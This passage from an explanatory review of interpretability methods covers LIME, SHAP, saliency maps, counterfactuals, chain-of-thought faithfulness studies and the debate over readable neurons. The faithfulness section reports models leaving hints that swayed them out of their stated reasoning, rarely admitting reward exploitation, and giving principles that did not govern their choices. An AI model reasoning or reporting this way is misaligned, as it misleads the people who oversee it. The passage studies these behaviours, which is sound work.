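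With a larger input, LIME can try only a sample of the possible copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified this random sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanations, although Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to it because distant copies carry little weight. They also acknowledged more basic limits. Removing patches will not reveal why a network classifies sepia photographs as "retro", because the colour is everywhere. And if a weighted sum poorly approximates the network's behaviour even near the input, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. The user can at least measure how well the sum fits the sampled copies and report that alongside the coefficients.

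### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint project among the people who took part. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to a model's inputs under the name SHAP. Imagine that the inputs start at some baseline and switch to their actual values one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in output when its turn comes, averaged over every possible order. The formula for input i is

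φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs, S runs through every group of inputs that leaves out i, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

For the approved applicant, the input is (1, 1), and we can take (0, 0) as the baseline. There are only two orders, so each has a weight of ½:

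φ₁ = ½ · [f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)] + ½ · [f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)]

AND: φ₁ = ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0) = 0.5

OR: φ₁ = ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0.5

By symmetry, φ₂ is also 0.5 under both rules. The fact added second gets all the credit under AND, and the fact added first gets it under OR, because that is when the output changes. Averaging over the two orders removes this difference, so the explanation is the same for both rules. Explaining more cases would help distinguish them. For an applicant with a steady income but no clean record, income gets 0 under AND and 1 under OR. But someone who asks about a decision usually receives an explanation of that decision alone.

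The main argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee consider explanations that add up a contribution from each input, and they require three properties. The contributions must sum to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. An absent input must contribute nothing. If the model changes so that an input makes at least as much difference as before in every context, that input's contribution must not fall. Only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's usual weightings do not produce Shapley values, though Lundberg and Lee found one that does. The theorem is a good reason to choose Shapley values if the aim is to divide up the output fairly, but it does not show that a fair division answers the question someone has about the model.

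Thirty inputs form more than a billion groups, so software has to estimate SHAP values. Most networks cannot accept a blank input, so SHAP averages over values that the missing inputs might take, often treating the inputs as independent. This can produce combinations that no real applicant would have, such as an age of 19 and a retirement pension.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the pixels of an image that most affect a network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures, for each pixel, how fast the score for the chosen answer would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The calculation resembles the backward pass used in training, but it continues to the input and doesn't change the weights. It requires access to the network's internals. Without that access, one can estimate the gradient by making many small changes to the image.

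A network can compute AND as ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and OR as x1 + x2 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). At (1, 1), the gradient for AND is 1 for both inputs. For OR it is 0 for both, because the output has levelled off at 1 and small changes no longer affect it. The gradient therefore distinguishes the two rules, but the OR map would be blank, as if neither input mattered, even though changing both to 0 would change the output from 1 (approval) to 0 (refusal).

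Integrated Gradients, a popular refinement, deals with blank maps by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), the AND gradient is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, and the OR gradient is the reverse. Both averages are 0.5, so the maps no longer distinguish AND from OR.

A map can also look convincing without depending much on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. Random weights erase what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change a great deal. Maps of plain gradients did, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, hardly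 changed when the upper layers became random and still traced the outline of the object. Some methods also produced similar maps whether the network was trained on correct or shuffled labels. Such maps partly resemble the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without any network. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, since a map can respond to the weights and still mislead.

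### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have led to a different decision: "you would have been accepted if your income had been £5,000 higher." To find one, a program searches for altered inputs that produce the desired outcome and keeps the one closest to the original. It may rule out changes nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of pounds to five times their years in their current job, and approves anyone who reaches 60. An applicant with £45,000 and two years scores 55. Either £5,000 more income or one more year in the job would be enough. Which change is "closest" depends on how the program compares £5,000 with a year of work, so the programmer again partly chooses the explanation.

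Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the model on the altered input and seeing whether the answer changes. But the result holds only for that alteration. If the network's score rises and then falls as income increases, an income of £50,000 might lead to approval and £60,000 to refusal. A counterfactual also doesn't describe how the network computes its answer, and the applicant may be unable to change one fact while keeping all the others fixed.

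For the applicant with both facts, the methods give these results:

| Method | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, all copies count equally | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LIME, close copies count most | 0.91 and 0.91 | 0.09 and 0.09 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Gradient | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Counterfactual | remove either fact | remove both facts |

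The values in the table are correct. The methods disagree because they measure different things, and anyone who knows the rules can see why, but nobody knows the rule a large network follows. Krishna and colleagues showed in 2022 that LIME, SHAP and similar methods often disagree about which inputs mattered most to the same decision. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) mentions an earlier example in which SHAP and Integrated Gradients differ and it is unclear which is correct.

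### What the theorems rule out

The main result of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns the use of SHAP or Integrated Gradients to work out how a model would respond to a change. A model with income as its only input shows the difficulty. Suppose the baseline applicant earns £20,000 and scores 0.2, while the applicant in question earns £50,000 and scores 0.6. The contributions must add up to the difference in scores, so income gets 0.4 whether the score keeps rising beyond £50,000 or peaked at £45,000 and is already falling. The applicant therefore cannot use this number to find out whether a small pay rise would help.

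The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It covers every method that meets two conditions: the contributions add up to the difference from the baseline, and when a model is just a sum of separate functions, one per input, the method handles each function separately. It also makes two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around the case in question, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about.
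- The possible models include ones that behave in any given way inside that neighbourhood and follow straight-line segments outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

A user who sees only the contributions may want to know which of two local behaviours the model has, such as a score that rises with income or one that falls. For any such pair, the rates at which the user is guaranteed to recognise each behaviour add up to at most 100%. Tossing a coin also achieves this total, with 50% for each. The proof relies on changing the model far away from the case, which affects the comparison with the baseline but not the behaviour the user is asking about.

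This result covers all the models that the assumptions allow, and training might seldom produce the ones on which the methods fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks, computed explanations for 20 test examples, and used the explanations to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The networks were small by today's standards, but the failures occurred in ordinary trained networks, not only in models constructed to make the methods fail.

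As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. Their example is a watermark covering ten pixels of an X-ray. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the networks that respond to the watermark, without false alarms. That many runs is feasible for a computer, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may vary together.

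*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when two inputs carry much the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, no ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and free of ties. Retraining with a new random seed can give an equally good model that relies more on the other input. The ranking then has to reverse, or it will be wrong about one of the models. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had top-ranked inputs that were unstable in this way.

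Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the explanations of 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties between inputs that cannot be separated. This suits someone who wants to know which facts tend to predict default. It suits a rejected applicant less well, because a single model made the decision and the average describes a group of models. If a lender's model relies on income and a retrained copy relies on debt, the difference between their explanations reflects a real difference between the models.

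### Testing explanations by changing the input

Language models accept free text, so a prompt can be changed in an enormous number of ways, but other language models can now search for the changes that affect the reply. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE in which an AI agent looks for odd behaviour in a model's replies, guesses at the cause, edits the prompt and runs the model again. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 was explaining code with a function that took two numbers labelled "max" and "min", and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 replies. Renaming the numbers "a" and "b" reduced the errors to one in 30 replies.

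This is good evidence about a cause, since the edit didn't change the code's arithmetic. But the evidence is about behaviour, and Karvonen and colleagues say they are not explaining the model's internal computation. They also treat the agent's written explanations with caution, because many are probably partly wrong, and use only the measured effects of the edits for scoring.

The researchers then used these measurements to test three tools that read a model's activations. One was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into a list of features, another described activations in ordinary language, and the third answered questions about them. An agent saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the model's behaviour. Agents that could consult any of the tools did no better than agents that only read the conversation. The tools' outputs usually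 mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The written descriptions presented one as the cause of the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers deliberately trained a hidden habit into a model and asked an investigator to find it. Habits that arise in ordinary training may be harder to detect. The comparison also let the agents look at activations but not alter them, so it did not test methods that intervene inside a network.

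### A model's own stated reasons

Language models can also generate explanations of their own answers. Many write a chain of thought before they answer, and most will give reasons afterwards if asked. Because the chain of thought comes first, it may be part of the computation as well as a description of it. People may therefore read it as a record of how the model reached its decision, though it may not be an accurate one.

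Such a record is difficult to check because, as *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) notes, the true internal process may be extremely complex. Researchers therefore introduce a cue whose influence they can measure, by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, the hint very likely influenced it, and a faithful account should mention it.

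Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025, with six types of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers made models mention the hints slightly more often, but then stopped helping. When training led models to exploit flaws in how they earned rewards, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

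Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with publicly available weights. The models answered 498 questions with and without hints, for a total of 41,832 runs, and switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of them. On average, they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints that came from unauthorised access to the answers 79.4% of the time, but only 35.5% of the time when the hint was that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. Larger models were not reliably more faithful than smaller ones.

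These figures are much higher than Anthropic's, but they do not show that models became more honest. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both experiments, scored 39% in Anthropic's and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counted as an acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A judge that assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint gave 69.7%, keyword matching alone gave 74.4%, and the third method gave 82.6%. A percentage for "faithfulness" therefore means little without the scoring rule.

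People who see only a model's final answer usually don't learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hints in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young reads this as suppression, but the answers may omit the hints simply because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

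Some evidence suggests that models settle on an answer before they write down their reasons. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports an experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's activations, to predict whether a model would use a hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes were as accurate as a language model that read the entire chain of thought. This fits the idea that the written reasoning sometimes justifies a choice already made. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. Multiple-choice questions with a hint may be close to the worst case for faithfulness, because a model can take the hint without working anything out.

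Planted hints catch a single kind of omission. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead asked whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its other decisions. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and asked for reasons. Other language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

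gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, their error rate falls from 20% to 14%, a gain of 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from a different model that had made the same decision helped less, even when that model was stronger, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

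Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every observer who read them predicted the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, was given a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle was the kind of reason a person might give, but it didn't govern the model's choices.

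Mayne and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it helps observers predict the model's behavior. This is a weaker standard than requiring it to describe the computation that took place. An explanation can help with prediction and still get the mechanism wrong, as when a model describes the addition method taught in schools but internally uses another. A correct explanation can also score poorly if observers misapply it.

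### Explanation or rationalisation

Critics of post-hoc methods compare them to rationalising, in which a person acts on impulse and afterwards thinks of a respectable reason. LIME computes a weighted sum, which is not what the network computes, and the two give different answers on some inputs. The critics conclude that an account that neither shares the network's procedure nor always matches its results provides little understanding, and may leave people thinking they understand the network when they don't. Rudin also argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read directly.

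Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) turn the objection into a dilemma in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. If we knew that a surrogate worked the same way as the network, the network would no longer be a black box and nobody would need the surrogate. So any surrogate that people do need is either unfaithful or not known to be faithful.

One reply from the philosophy of science is that surrogates can be informative even though they are inaccurate. Scientists often learn from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. No real gas behaves this way, but the law still helps people understand why a sealed can may burst in a fire. The false assumptions keep the equation simple and convey that the forces between molecules make little difference under ordinary conditions. LIME may work in the same way. When it greys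 out the background of a photograph, it falsely represents the background as having no influence, but this usefully conveys that small changes there would hardly matter.

The comparison with the gas law shows that a surrogate can be useful without being an exact copy. But chemists know roughly at which pressures the gas law fails, and they can check it against more accurate equations. A LIME user has only a measure of how well the surrogate fits the model on sampled variations of one input. Some simplifications also remove the information the user wanted, as Shapley values do with the difference between AND and OR. A surrogate can therefore help answer questions such as "which small changes to this case would have altered the decision?", provided that someone reruns the model to check the answer. It cannot show which part of the network produced the decision, because none of its parts correspond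 to the network's.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends the methods for a different purpose, learning about the world. Its main example is a study in which Klein and colleagues trained networks to detect type 2 diabetes from images of pancreas tissue. Research on the disease has concentrated on beta cells, which make insulin. Explanation methods indicated that the best network relied more on other cells and nerve tissue. They also highlighted fat cells near the islets, which are clusters of hormone-producing cells. The researchers then measured the distances directly and found that islets in diabetic patients were significantly closer to fat cells, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

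The principle behind this, which Oh calls "bounded factivity", is that an explanation may simplify as long as its users state its limits and test what follows from it. In the diabetes study, the finding about fat cells rests on the measurements, so it would hold even if the explanation had misdescribed the network. The defence is therefore strong for scientists looking for ideas, but of almost no use to a patient who wants to know why the network classified their own tissue as diabetic. Oh also limits the argument to models that make predictions for science and excludes generative models, so it doesn't support a chatbot's explanations of itself. The idealisation reply could cover such explanations where they have been shown to help people predict the model's behaviour, but the misleading 5% to 15% look just like the rest.

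A rejected applicant can get useful information from these methods if the lender checks a counterfactual against the model. An engineer can get a lead, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the word "Posting", and then look for the fault. A supervisor who worries about hidden behaviour gets much less. The extra neuron from earlier, h3 = ReLU(x1 − 10), outputs zero until x1 passes 10, so its gradient is zero at ordinary inputs. LIME's copies and the Shapley calculation use only the values 0 and 1, and a search for the nearest counterfactual stops long before x1 reaches 10, so all of these explanations would be the same with or without h3. To find it, the supervisor would have to try an input with x1 above 10 or read the weights.

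## Whether the parts of a network can be read

To explain the design of a large network, as "count, then cancel" does for the tiny one, researchers have to find parts whose jobs a person can describe. Neurons are the obvious candidates, since every trained model has them and they were the right parts for the counting network. But for several years most interpretability researchers thought neurons were the wrong parts to study. Several papers and essays challenged that view in autumn 2026.

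### Why neurons seemed unfit

Researchers usually find out what a neuron does by running the network on many images or texts, picking out the inputs that activate the neuron most, and looking for what those inputs have in common. In early work on image networks, they found some neurons that matched recognisable concepts and others that had no obvious theme. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes the most famous of these, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

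Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Such a neuron is awkward to use in an explanation. If it feeds another neuron that detects pets, "this neuron signals a cat" is true for some images and false for others, and somebody has to work out which case applies to each image.

Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

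### Storing more features than neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, in which features outnumber neurons and have to share them. A small example shows how three features can fit into two numbers. Give each feature an arrow of length 1 on a flat sheet, with 120 degrees between neighbouring arrows:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network records which features are present by adding up their arrows and storing the resulting pair of numbers. A later neuron reads a feature back by multiplying each stored number by the matching number in that feature's arrow, adding the two products and applying ReLU.

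| Features present | Stored pair | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single feature is recovered perfectly, because the readings for the other two are negative and ReLU sets them to zero. When two features are present, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. Language has many of these, since most of the subjects a model can represent are absent from any given sentence. But the stored numbers are hard to interpret one at a time. The first number, for example, responds to all three features, since it is 1 when A is present and −0.5 when B or C is present.

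Only n arrows can be exactly perpendicular in a space of n numbers. If some overlap is allowed, the explainer *what are polysemantic neurons* estimates that the number of features that fit grows exponentially, to roughly exp(C·n), where C depends on the amount of overlap. With 4,096 numbers, two arrows chosen at random typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 1.6%. The overlaps add up to noise of about 10% of one feature's strength when 40 such features are present at once, and to noise as large as the signal when 4,096 are present.

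Superposition can happen, since small networks trained on artificial data arrange rare features in triangles and pentagons. But polysemantic neurons in a large model don't prove that the model uses superposition. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other ways for neurons to become polysemantic. In the simplest, the features are perpendicular but do not line up with the neurons. For instance, one neuron could hold x1 + x2 and another x1 − x2. Both neurons respond to both features, yet there are only as many features as neurons, and adding or subtracting the two activations separates the features. In another, the network represents features nonlinearly. In the third, it builds representations by composition, and these do not divide into features at all.

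### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the problem, then directions in the space of activations should make better parts than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find these directions. It takes the list of activations a at some point in the model, computes a strength fᵢ for every feature on a much longer list, and uses the strengths to rebuild the activations:

f = ReLU(W·a + b)

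â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is the arrow for one feature and has length 1. Training adjusts W, b and the arrows to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the total strength of the autoencoder's hidden activations. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty.

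The triangle shows why the penalty is necessary. The pair (0.5, 0.87) is A + B. Because the three arrows add up to zero, it is also 2A + 2B + C, and infinitely many other combinations. All of them have zero reconstruction error, so training on that error alone would not favour any of them. The penalty is 2λ for A + B and 5λ for 2A + 2B + C, so training favours the shorter description. After training, researchers label each feature much as they would label a neuron, by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest.

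The penalty can also distort the result. If only A is present, at strength 1, the autoencoder minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the strength it assigns to A is 0.9. Later designs reduce this shrinkage. A subtler problem arises when two features, such as "red" and "square", often occur together. If their arrows are perpendicular, the penalty is 2λ for listing them separately but only about 1.41λ for a single "red square" arrow halfway between them. The penalty therefore favours listing "red square" even if the model always handles colour and shape separately.

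Sparse autoencoders also assume that a feature is a direction and that a larger activation in that direction means more of the same feature. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges this with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that steered towards one task each, but towards an unrelated task when added together. Because Hewitt trained the vectors to have these properties, the experiment shows that a model can respond to directions in this way, but not how often its own features behave like this.

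Researchers would have little reason to use autoencoders if neurons worked equally well. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse as autoencoder features, so an explanation built from neurons need not involve more parts than one built from autoencoder features. They then built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons.

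### The case for neurons

Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the view that networks are tangled. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit that researchers later used to introduce superposition. In this circuit, part of an image network called InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons. Under the superposition hypothesis, later neurons should recover the car feature from that combination. Cammarata now writes that none do, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure the hypothesis predicts.

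According to the essay, published in October 2026, InceptionV1's later layers were messy because of its architecture, and weak tools made them look worse. Cammarata retrained the network with standard architectural improvements, leaving its size and training data unchanged. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks use superposition when they run short of neurons, the small versions should have mixed unrelated things together. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where the larger versions had neurons for particular cars. These results are good evidence about one family of image networks.

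Cammarata argues that most neurons in language models that seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things can be explained by how they developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". To someone who saw only the finished neuron, these triggers would seem unrelated. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalisation.

The essay's best-known number comes from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, in which Cammarata put the share of "neuron poles" with a single main job at about 90%, though many of these also respond to a few minor, related things. Roughly 7% do two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the other 2–4%. A neuron's two poles are its strongly positive and strongly negative activations. Both are possible because neurons in such models compute two weighted sums, a gate g and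 a second value u, and their activation is SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. If g = 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u = 2 and −5.7 when u = −2. If g = −3, it stays within 0.3 of zero for both values of u.

This does not mean that 90% of neurons have one job. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and the two jobs might be unrelated. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its seemingly unrelated activations turned out to occur just before the word "boat". The labelling tool had missed this pattern because it used only earlier text.

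The "boat" example shows that a poor tool can make a neuron look messier than it is. People can also make a neuron look simpler than it is, because they are good at inventing connections. A cat's face and the front of a car both have two round, shiny things side by side above a wide opening, so someone could describe the polysemantic neuron that responds to both as having a single job. A description is more convincing if it also predicts what the neuron will do on new inputs.

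### Removing activations and predicting them

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) ran such tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a mixture of experts, meaning that each MLP layer contains many small MLPs, the experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In each layer, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. They report that this raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

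The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the original loss was 2, a rise of 2.9% means that the model typically gives the correct token about 6% less probability than before. So for ordinary prediction, most of a neuron's influence comes from its strong activations. A different set of neurons is strong for each token, so the 92% that are left out for one token may matter for another. The result shows only how few neurons the model needs, not whether those neurons have functions that can be described.

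The average loss over ordinary text is also insensitive to rare behaviour. Suppose one token in 10,000 belongs to an important behaviour, and the removal cuts the model's probability for that token from 90% to 0.1%. The behaviour would almost disappear, but the average loss would rise by less than 0.001.

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents study individual neurons and write short descriptions of them. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

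- **Detection.** A judge model read a description and a passage, and predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token where it was strong, and the researchers put the predictions in place of the real activations. This recovered 73% of the damage that ablating the neuron had caused, as a share of the most that could be restored.
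- **Synthesis.** The descriptions allowed a model to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the easiest to pass. The description "ships" would distinguish a passage about the Titanic from random text, but not from a passage about a ferry. And 95% accuracy may be too low for finding rare events. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time about each kind of passage, the judge will raise about 50 false alarms for every correct one. The simulation test is more demanding because the predicted activation has to replace the neuron's real one inside the model, and 73% is a good result, though it covers only strong activations. The synthesis test makes it unlikely that the descriptions fit only the examples the agents used to write them, but a neuron could pass and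 still respond to other things that nobody has described.

Tigges and colleagues report that most neurons have a single role, or one role that matters far more than their others. They found these roles by tracing which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### What a neuron contributes

Most evidence against neurons was about what triggers them, but a neuron's trigger and its effect may differ. Whenever an MLP neuron fires, it adds a fixed output vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore examined what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on prompts about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and on prompts about who wrote the fourth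 Gospel. It contributes the name "John" in both cases, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its triggers.

Their research, which Anthropic published, tested three objections to using neurons as parts:

1. **Neurons mix concepts.** In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.
2. **Layers use different codes.** If the same numbers meant different things in different layers, nobody could compare neurons across the model. The researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.
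3. **Facts have no particular location.** It usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. However, those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Shone and Dunlap interpreted the output vectors with the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The J-lens identifies the concepts that a model is poised to put into words, so the 1% figure may miss contributions that have no verbal form. The researchers also concede part of the third objection in their answer to it. If a fact involves many neurons, somebody still has to explain how they combine to produce the answer, even if each neuron has a sensible label.

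### A smaller share, but more neurons

Goodfire measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study measured how many of the strongest neuron activations each model needed per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%.

In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in the other three families too:

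| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For a complete account of how a model handles one token, the number of activations matters more than the share. Reading 286,000 activations at ten seconds each would take about a month without a break. AI agents could read them faster, but the result would still be a very long list. An account of a single behaviour might need far fewer neurons, since this test requires the model to keep nearly all its predictive ability.

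Part of the increase may come from how the study set its limit. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a limit of 2.9% of the loss is stricter in absolute terms. For example, the limit would be 0.087 for a small model with a loss of 3 and 0.058 for a large model with a loss of 2. This probably doesn't account for much of a twentyfold rise, but comparing the models at equal absolute limits would help show how much it contributes.

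The study also raises two questions about mixture-of-experts models. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which processes every token, unchanged. If its neurons are included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although ranking all the active neurons together would reduce this to 12%. The other question is whether the router makes neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends only French text to one expert, every neuron in that expert will seem to specialize in French. In two models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with an automatic clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The study does not include this check for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

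### Which text, and how readable

The choice of text may matter as much as the choice of model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want to understand a model's mechanisms largely to predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that works on familiar text may fail in those situations. The author suggests testing neurons on gibberish, "glitch" tokens that trigger odd behaviour, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The author also asks whether people can learn more from an explanation than from reading the prompt. The tools tested by Karvonen and colleagues did not meet this standard.

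Shone and Dunlap are proposing experiments here and have not shown that neurons fail on such text, but they cite earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. For instance, a researcher who studied the extra neuron h3 only on ordinary inputs would never see it fire and would have nothing to describe.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made the more general objection that Cammarata's claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). The objection is serious because a label is not an explanation. Someone can read "Titanic" beside a neuron without knowing what the model will do when the neuron fires.

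*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also gives evidence against explaining networks through their neurons. It compares the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with the network's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The most important components explained the network more completely than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found the components easier to interpret. But AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could attribute this result to an old architecture as well.

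### Crowding between the layers

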